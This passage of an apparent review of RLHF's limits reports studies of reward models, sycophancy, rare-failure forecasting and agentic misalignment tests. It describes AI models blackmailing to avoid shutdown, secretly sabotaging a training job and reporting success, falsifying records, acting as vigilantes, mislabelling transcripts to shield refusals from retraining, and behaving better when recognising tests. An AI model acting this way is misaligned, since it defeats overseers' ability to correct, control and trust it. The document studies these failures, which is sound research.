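That is a fair model of some rating work, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on whether an answer is true. It doesn't show how often that condition holds in ordinary RLHF. It probably holds most often for long or specialised answers, which a rater can't check in a few minutes.

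### Helping the raters

One remedy is to give raters an AI assistant that points out possible mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. They sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

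Assistance can also make raters less watchful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of this in 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. With the kinds of help they tested, raters could become more accurate overall while correcting the AI's errors less often.

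Shi and colleagues also tried combining judgements that people and AI made separately, which avoids tempting people to defer to the AI. People and models made different mistakes, so a combination could in principle beat both, but on average the methods tested did little better than the better of the two alone. If the AI judge and the model in training both miss the same kind of error, a rater who trusts the judge will repeat that error in the ratings.

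### Agreement as context for the next turn

Sycophancy could cause drift across a conversation. If a user mentions a false belief and the model, which RLHF has trained to be agreeable, endorses it, that endorsement becomes part of the context. The most natural continuation in the next turn is to build on it, and to correct the error the model would have to contradict itself as well as the user.

If a model has a 10% chance of endorsing the belief in each reply until it first does so, and a 50% chance afterwards, it will endorse it about 2.4 times on average in ten replies, compared with once at a constant 10%. Standard RLHF gives the model little training in withdrawing an earlier endorsement, because it normally trains only the final reply.

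*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding from SycEval, a 2025 sycophancy test, that once a model changes its answer to agree with a user, it often keeps agreeing in later turns. But the model may keep agreeing because it was unsure of the answer from the start. *FIGS* (2026) adds that SycEval counts every changed answer as sycophancy, including changes that the user's argument justified.

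In the medical conversations tested in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to false claims in 2.0% of single-turn tests and 8.7% of multi-turn tests when the user offered no evidence. Fake sources raised the single-turn rate to as much as 3.1% but lowered the multi-turn rate to as little as 5.7%, so the effects of different kinds of user pressure evidently don't simply add together. Comparing single-turn and multi-turn tests also doesn't separate the effect of the user's persistence from that of the model's earlier replies.

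Some of the effect of context comes from information about the user rather than the model's own words. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tended to agree more when they had information from earlier use, including a stored profile of the user, though the size of the effect varied between models. A model responding to a profile is unlikely to be copying its own past agreement, because the profile describes the user. Separating the causes would require an experiment similar to Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, but one that keeps the user's messages fixed and replaces the model's earlier endorsements with corrections.

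The spiral can also involve the user, who becomes more confident after each endorsement and makes stronger claims. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this with users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Each user starts undecided about a claim and exchanges messages with a chatbot for 100 rounds. Simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false more often when the chatbot tailored its false statements to their opinions than when it made false statements regardless of their opinions.

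Real conversations contain plenty of flattery that could feed such a loop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the logs it analysed ascribed grand significance to the user, and that the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The percentage is calculated over whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether early flattery made later flattery more likely.

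## How many rare situations can ratings cover?

People can rate only responses to the prompts that developers give them, and a random sample of ordinary prompts contains few rare situations. A popular model will still encounter those situations because it is used in so many conversations. Developers therefore rely on the reward model to score responses in cases unlike any that people rated. Tests suggest that its scores are fairly reliable when the wording is unfamiliar, but much less reliable when the situation changes what counts as a good answer.

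### The arithmetic of random prompts

Suppose a situation arises once in 100,000 conversations, and developers draw 50,000 prompts at random for people to rate. The probability that none of them contains the situation is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 61\%$$

Suppose a situation occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. If the model takes part in a billion conversations, about 10,000 of them will contain that situation. Developers would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including even one example.

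Published datasets can be too small to cover rare situations. InstructGPT's comparisons used 33,000 prompts, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model fitted to 82,000 pairs of responses. A random sample of 82,000 prompts would have a 44% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000 prompts.

A single rare situation may not matter much, but there are many of them. If a thousand situations each arise once in 100,000 conversations, together they make up 1% of all conversations. A random sample of 50,000 prompts would include about 500 prompts from these situations, but it would miss about 600 of the thousand situations and include another 300 only once.

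A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability $f$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in 50,000 independent conversations is $(1-f)^{50{,}000}$. This chance drops to 5% when $f$ is about 6 in 100,000, so with 95% confidence such a test rules out only higher failure rates. At 6 in 100,000, a billion conversations would contain about 60,000 failures. The same calculation applies to test miles for self-driving cars.

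Even when the sample includes the situation, raters need a good response and a bad one to compare. If the model already behaves well in this situation 99% of the time, the chance that a pair contains one of each is $2\times0.99\times0.01$, or about 2%. In nearly all the other pairs both responses are good, so the rater chooses on something else, such as style. If the situation arises once in 100,000 prompts, developers would need about five million random prompts to expect one pair with a good and a bad response. Ranking more responses per prompt helps a little. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine, and a set of nine would include a bad response about 9% of the time.

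The remaining 1% still adds up. In 10,000 cases it produces about 100 failures, or one in every 10 million conversations.

### What the reward model does with unfamiliar cases

A reward model scores any prompt and response, however unlike the rated examples they are. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how reliable those scores are on unfamiliar text. They had a public reward model, whose training data included English summaries, choose between summaries that people had already compared. Then they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

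| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did. In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they scrambled the responses slightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident about slightly unusual text. Heavier scrambling lowered its confidence too.

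Even completely random prompts reduced the reward model's accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the model's scores may have depended little on the text being summarised. A reward model that ignores the prompt can handle unfamiliar prompts, but it can't detect when a situation calls for a different answer.

Newer reward models also have trouble picking the response that suits the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used language models to write four responses in different styles to each request, then four versions of the request, each suited to a different response. For example, one version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These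 requests are not rare, so the weakness isn't limited to unusual situations.

A change of subject can reduce a reward model's accuracy much more than a change of language. In one experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), two types of reward model were correct on about 97 to 98% of familiar comparisons, but on only 52 to 56% of comparisons in a new domain.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on real users' prompts that no earlier test had used. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, since models must now pick the best of four responses rather than the better of two.

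Their training experiment is stronger evidence that coverage of prompts matters. They trained the same language model with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Most of the decent reward models gave similar results, whatever their benchmark scores. But the trained model was significantly worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used for reinforcement learning. It was worse still when the reward model and the language model had different starting models, even if both starting models came from the same pretrained base.

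#### From short questions to long tasks

A reward model can score well in one setting and close to chance in another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 and got 97% on its safety questions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on transcripts of agents using software tools. In the safety part, it had to prefer a proper refusal to alternatives such as complying with a harmful request or refusing only after giving some help. It chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other reward models that output a single score got between 49% and 59%. The test had only 51 safety pairs, so each score could be off by about 14 points, but that is far too little to explain the drop from 97%.

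GPT-5 did much better, scoring 85% when Wang and colleagues prompted it to act as a judge. A capable general model can evidently recognise many good refusals that specialised reward models miss. But every type of judge became less accurate as transcripts got longer, and several did worse than chance on transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. Judges also often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a transcript if it followed a series of harmless, successful steps. That is a serious weakness in a signal meant to correct drift, because drift causes most of its damage late in long tasks.

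The same Skywork model also did badly in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which compared reward models two at a time on the pairs of responses they disagreed about most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which reward model was right. The Skywork model came last of ten and agreed with Claude on only 25% of its disputed pairs. This is weak evidence of its everyday accuracy because the pairs were chosen for disagreement, but a reward model's worst errors may matter most once a language model starts to exploit them.

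Where ratings give little guidance, the reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on two families of open models, Llama and Gemma, had systematically different values even after training on the same preference data.

### When is extrapolation reasonable?

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, give a mathematical condition under which training on a limited set of prompts is enough. They describe each prompt $x$ and response $a$ by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,a)$, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

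$$r(x,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)$$

Training can determine a feature's weight only if the feature varies among the responses to a training prompt. Suppose the true reward is $h-5d$, where $h$ measures helpfulness and $d$ is 1 if the response reveals someone's private address and 0 otherwise. If no response in training reveals an address, $d$ is always 0, and any weight for it fits the data equally well. In use, the model may have to choose between a response with $h=1$ that reveals an address and one with $h=0.8$ that does not. The true rewards are −4 and 0.8, but a model that gives $d$ no weight scores them 1 and 0.8 and prefers the response that reveals the address.

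The feature-coverage condition requires the features of every possible prompt and response to lie almost entirely in directions along which the training features vary. The part outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. Li and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

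The theorem assumes that training covers rare situations, so it doesn't show that RLHF handles them. Its guarantee also weakens when a feature varies very little. If responses reveal an address only in a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations, and then only 1% of the time, the average variance of $d$ is about one in ten million, and the bound is useless for any realistic number of prompts. Li and colleagues also assume that training uses the true rewards, so their theorem doesn't account for errors in a reward model fitted to ratings. They tested the theory only in simulations.

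Extrapolating from ratings to a rare situation is reasonable when the situation combines familiar considerations in a new way. Raters may never have compared letters of complaint about a faulty harpsichord, but they have compared many polite and rude letters. Extrapolation is risky when the right answer depends on something that made no difference in the rated pairs, or when a usual preference should be reversed. For example, raters usually reward an agent for finishing a task, but occasionally the agent should stop and ask.

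*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a similar limit for a system that predicts whether an agent's attempt at a task will succeed. Its predictions carried over well to agents absent from its training data when the tasks were familiar. Training did not improve its predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### Looking for rare cases on purpose

Developers can produce rare situations through red-teaming, in which people or language models write prompts intended to make a model fail. Suppose a set of 50,000 prompts includes 500 that red-teamers wrote to present the one-in-100,000 situation, in versions where the model fails half the time. With two responses to each, those 500 prompts would yield about 250 informative pairs. A random set of 50,000 prompts would yield 0.01 on average.

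But somebody has to think of the situation first, just as Pomerleau had to foresee that the van would stray towards the edge of the road. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find failures too unusual to occur in practice and still miss real ones because it tests the wrong situations.

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

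#### Choosing what people rate

Once developers have a large set of comparisons, they can save human attention for the difficult ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every comparison according to written instructions, then trained a reward model on those labels. The reward model mostly learned the patterns in the easy cases. GPT-4o's labels were more likely to be wrong where the reward model's scores contradicted them or only weakly supported them. People relabelled a selection of those cases, and the researchers trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

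On a public dataset of assistant conversations, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 90% with 6% of the human labels that full annotation would have needed. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 79% to 88% with 7% of the labels. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons improved accuracy only slightly. Repeating the process without any human labels left accuracy at about 75%.

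This approach makes better use of ratings but can't add a prompt that the dataset lacks. It could also miss a rare case that GPT-4o gets wrong if the wrong label happens to fit the patterns in the easy cases. Xu and colleagues left out many uncertain comparisons to keep mistaken labels out of each new round, which they acknowledge reduces coverage.

#### AI judges with written principles

The experiment by Xu and colleagues also suggests how well AI judges with written principles, like those in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, can replace human raters, because GPT-4o's instructions included principles for judging responses. The researchers trained language models with DPO on different sets of labels, and another AI judge compared the trained models with the starting model.

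| Labels used for training | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as useful as human ones for summaries, but they brought no improvement for assistant conversations. Xu and colleagues didn't tune the instructions closely, so better ones might have helped.

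A written principle can apply to situations that nobody has listed. "Do not reveal a private person's address" covers a conversation about genealogy as well as one about an angry neighbour. However, the judge has to recognise when the principle applies. In the safety part of the test by Wang and colleagues, general models acting as judges scored from 41% to 85%.

More judges can't make up for missing prompts. At the prices Lambert gives, five million AI judgements would cost less than $50,000, compared with at least $5 million for human ones. But if the prompts are a random sample, those five million judgements would include about one informative pair for the one-in-100,000 situation. Language models can also write prompts. Jones and colleagues had Claude write sets of 100,000 for their tests, but someone still had to tell it what sort of prompt to write.

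### Estimating rare behaviour before release

Developers can try to estimate how often a model will misbehave even if they never see it do so in testing. Jones and colleagues describe 2024 work by Wu and Hilton that forecast how often a model would produce one particular token in response to artificial prompts. Jones and colleagues' own method covers broader behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

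The method uses the fact that a model's answers vary. A prompt that produces a refusal today may produce instructions once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it either by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, more cheaply, by calculating the probability that the model gives to a specific harmful answer. They then look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ they find that roughly

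$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. This means that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose tests show that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The factor is then 0.75, and the formula gives these forecasts:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability above | Source |
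|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A large deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were too low about a third of the time, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect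 what a model does in practice.

The forecasts can also make red-teaming more efficient. When used to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, they identified the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when one option was at least a hundred times better.

These tests used at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the samples used to make the forecasts, and both sets came from the same source. The method therefore applies only to rare failures on the kinds of prompts that the test set includes.

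#### Comparing forecasts with real use

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, checked forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour against what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes.

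The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Difficult prompts are evidently a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use, though they may be useful for training.

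A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, was about as accurate overall as the simulation because many rates barely changed. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test software and the real product. To check, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun by its predecessor and conversations it had begun itself. The estimated rates for the two sets differed by no more than about 2.5 times. For these behaviours, it didn't matter very much which model had written the earlier replies,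 which suggests that drift across turns played a limited part. But GPT-5.4 and its predecessor are closely related, and the data came from ChatGPT rather than from agents doing long tasks.

The study could reliably detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The simulation would have only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure. Once in 10 million is also the failure rate in the example of a model that behaves badly 1% of the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations.

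One suggested approach is to sample more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correct for the uneven sample. Suppose a filter selects one conversation in 1,000 and catches nearly all the failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations occurs about once in 10,000 of the selected ones, so a sample of 100,000 selected conversations should contain about ten. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all conversations. This method can't detect failures that the filter misses.

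In 2026, researchers published several other methods for estimating rare behaviour, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists many of them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways to generate examples of a rare behaviour directly, using behaviours that software can recognise from patterns in the text, such as profanity or an unexpected change of language. Raters could compare such examples. But a method that starts from past conversations can't cover everything a new model will be able to do. If the new model has a tool that earlier models lacked, those conversations contain no examples of its use, however many of them developers sample.

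## How do models behave in situations the ratings did not cover?

Training on one kind of conversation can change a model's behaviour in very different settings, but developers can't yet predict when it will. Anthropic found that models aligned mostly on chats misbehaved when they could use software tools. It then fixed much of this by training on examples without tools. Models also have trouble in long conversations and when an answer has already begun badly, where their own output helps create the unfamiliar context.

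### Claude 4 and the fictional dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as autonomous agents in invented organisations. In one test, the model could read and send emails. The emails it read showed that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to expose the affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude 4's misconduct. Nearly all of the model's training in being helpful, honest and harmless had been RLHF on ordinary chats, with no tool use. This training might have rewarded misconduct by accident, or training in other skills might have had bad side effects. Or the chats might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

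They think the gap was largely responsible. In many science fiction stories, machines turn on their makers, and a prompt about an AI facing shutdown resembles the opening of such a story. On this account, the model blackmails because blackmail is likely to come next in the plot, as Sydney's declaration of love may have been.

In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training had apparently become attached to a character called Claude, and had less influence when the model wrote as a different character. The model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude.

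Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the pretraining habits directly. They trained a base model, one with only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than a copy trained without the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

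Their last argument is that misbehaviour kept falling when they gave a small Claude model further reinforcement learning, even without special preparation. They take this as evidence against both explanations that blame later training. The result makes accidental rewards for misconduct a less likely explanation, but because the reinforcement learning used only tasks that target harmlessness, it is weak evidence about side effects from training in other skills, such as programming. Better stories could also reduce a fault that pretraining had not caused. The gap is the most plausible explanation, but the experiments don't rule out a contribution from the rest of Claude 4's training.

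### Better reasons and better actions

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix this by training on situations very similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of such dilemmas, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to an AI judge, the assistant had resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%.

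Selecting transcripts with the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model it used in RLHF, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of proper conduct in such settings. If so, the ratings did not adequately cover the situations Claude handled badly, and more optimisation against the same reward model would not have corrected its behaviour there.

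Changing the explanations in the examples helped much more, reducing misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers added instructions to the prompt when generating responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, then removed them before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss why the tempting action would be wrong.

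The most efficient examples were very different from the tests. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude has no tools, and nobody is threatening to shut it down. One user, who designs the cyber defences of a power grid, asks how much more freedom automated systems should have to act without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests limiting automatic action to steps that are easy to reverse.

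| Examples used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, right action | 30 | 15% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | 29 | about 3% |
| More near-copies with better reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The advice chats worked as well as a set of near-copies about 28 times as large. They also produced the best overall score on a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, so the improvement extended beyond the tests in the table.

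Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so choosing ethical subjects was not enough on its own.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training on near-copies of test scenarios. After this training, its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from the training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so some of its good behaviour evidently depended on recognising the test.

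### Does every situation need ratings?

The Claude case supports the view that ratings have to cover a broad range of situations. RLHF on chats had been good enough for a chatbot, but it did not reliably control the same model once the model had tools, and the preference model did not help either.

Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that even superficial variety in training matters. They took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, kept the request unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Mixing in these versions made behaviour on the tests improve faster. The effect was small but significant, and it suggests that when a model is trained only on plain chats, its good behaviour depends partly on the input looking like a plain chat.

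Yet the advice chats are strong evidence that people don't have to rate every situation. Training on them almost eliminated the misbehaviour, even though they included no tools, threat of shutdown or opportunity for blackmail. Like the tests, they involved a conflict between reaching a goal and respecting a rule. If that conflict seldom affected which answer was better in ordinary chats, training on those chats would have taught the model little about how to resolve it. A few thousand well-written answers about other people's dilemmas may have taught it how.

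Good principles may still not cover dangers nobody has thought of. To generate the advice chats, the researchers first described the problem that worried them, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. They knew which failure they were trying to fix, but they did not have to list all the situations in which that failure might occur.

The repair also relied mostly on imitation. The main experiments used supervised fine-tuning on text that Claude had written, and no person compared the responses. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts work similarly in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. For this failure, the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than the choice between imitation and rewards.

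Teaching the constitution through documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented articles, podcast transcripts and stories consistent with the constitution, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats containing the same information. But it still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a sign that it had not fully taken on the character it had learned about.

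### New failures in newer models

By summer 2026, Anthropic had applied these methods to every model it had released since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests. Lynch and colleagues then looked for different failures in models from six companies. An AI auditor played the other characters in each invented workplace, and the researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had to run a training job that it had objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the job in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the job's data with zeros and reported success. Most Claude models also interfered without permission in some runs, but they told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs.

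In another scenario, a company founder wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs GPT-5.5 identified the fraud and refused to help, and in others it used the founder's laptop to warn investors without permission. OpenAI's published rules call for a refusal in such cases and forbid both helping with the fraud and acting as a vigilante.

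Claude models did badly at judging other AIs. Researchers showed them transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" would be the label that discouraged refusals, the error rate was 3%.

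A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced these errors. Many of the Claude judges then declined to give a label, which Anthropic's rules allow, but some still gave wrong labels when "decline to label" was one of the choices.

In their written reasoning, the judges often defended the ethical refusal and objected to training it away, so a return to pretraining habits doesn't explain this failure well. Teaching a model general reasons may have led it to apply them where its developers wanted an accurate measurement. If so, broad generalisation can carry values into new situations without the limits that should accompany them.

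These rates are poor estimates of everyday behaviour. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they hadn't found the version in which that model would fail. The transcripts for the labelling test all involved refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so comparisons with other companies' models are especially unreliable.

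Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, is less hopeful about alignment training in general. He wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice chats is compatible with this, because they were the best of many sets the researchers tried, and almost the same chats barely worked without one round of rewriting. Developers can find training that generalises well, but they still have to do so by experiment.

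#### When training on one set makes another worse

Rewards can also make a model worse outside the training set. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model to show how. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of several policies $\pi_i$, and $w_i$ is the probability that it follows each one:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

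If training can change only the policies' weights, it shifts weight towards the policies that get the most reward on the training prompts. With enough training, the weight of every other policy approaches zero. What a policy does on other prompts does not affect this outcome.

Barzdukas and colleagues made such a mixture by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on two characters' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question had a label, A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

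The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, checking the answers automatically. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions were labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model now always answered as Alice, though it still had the knowledge needed to answer them.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and then training on 2026 did not help with 2027. In principle, a developer could keep collecting new ratings indefinitely without improving the model's answers for the following year.

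The researchers built the failure into the model, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't establish that it is common. By contrast, Claude's behaviour on the blackmail tests improved during reinforcement learning on quite different tasks. But both experiments show that good scores on the training prompts don't determine how a model behaves elsewhere.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

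Such cases are too rare for a random sample of prompts to include many. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Only some of those would come late in a long conversation, so OpenAI deliberately selected difficult cases to test its models.

On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations chosen because they were especially likely to go wrong. The two sets contain different cases, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models handle long conversations better than short ones.

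Ratings remain uncertain even when experts give them. When clinicians judged whether responses in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed on everyday requests.

Another update dealt with risks that become clear only gradually, as when a request looks harmless until the model connects it with something the user wrote much earlier. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

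The same update added short notes that record serious warning signs from earlier conversations and remind the model of them when they become relevant. Like the reminders that corrected the count in Serval's ledger experiment, these notes put the important facts in the context so that the model doesn't have to find them by itself.

OpenAI's figures don't show why safeguards weaken. The model may lose track of instructions in a long text, or its earlier replies may make it more likely to produce similar ones, as in the self-conditioning experiments. One later result supports the first explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this skill kept a model aligned for longer.

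Another possibility is that the model gradually leaves its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues identified a direction in models' internal activity that measures how strongly they are acting as the standard assistant. Models tended to drift from that character when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature. Keeping the internal activity within a normal range made their behaviour more stable. This suggests that drift depends on the subject of a conversation as well as its length, so limiting the number of turns would only partly prevent it.

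### Practising with simulated users

Standard RLHF trains only the final reply in a conversation, but a simulated user lets the model practise on whole conversations. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (May 2026), Wang, Yuan and colleagues analysed and tested what this adds.

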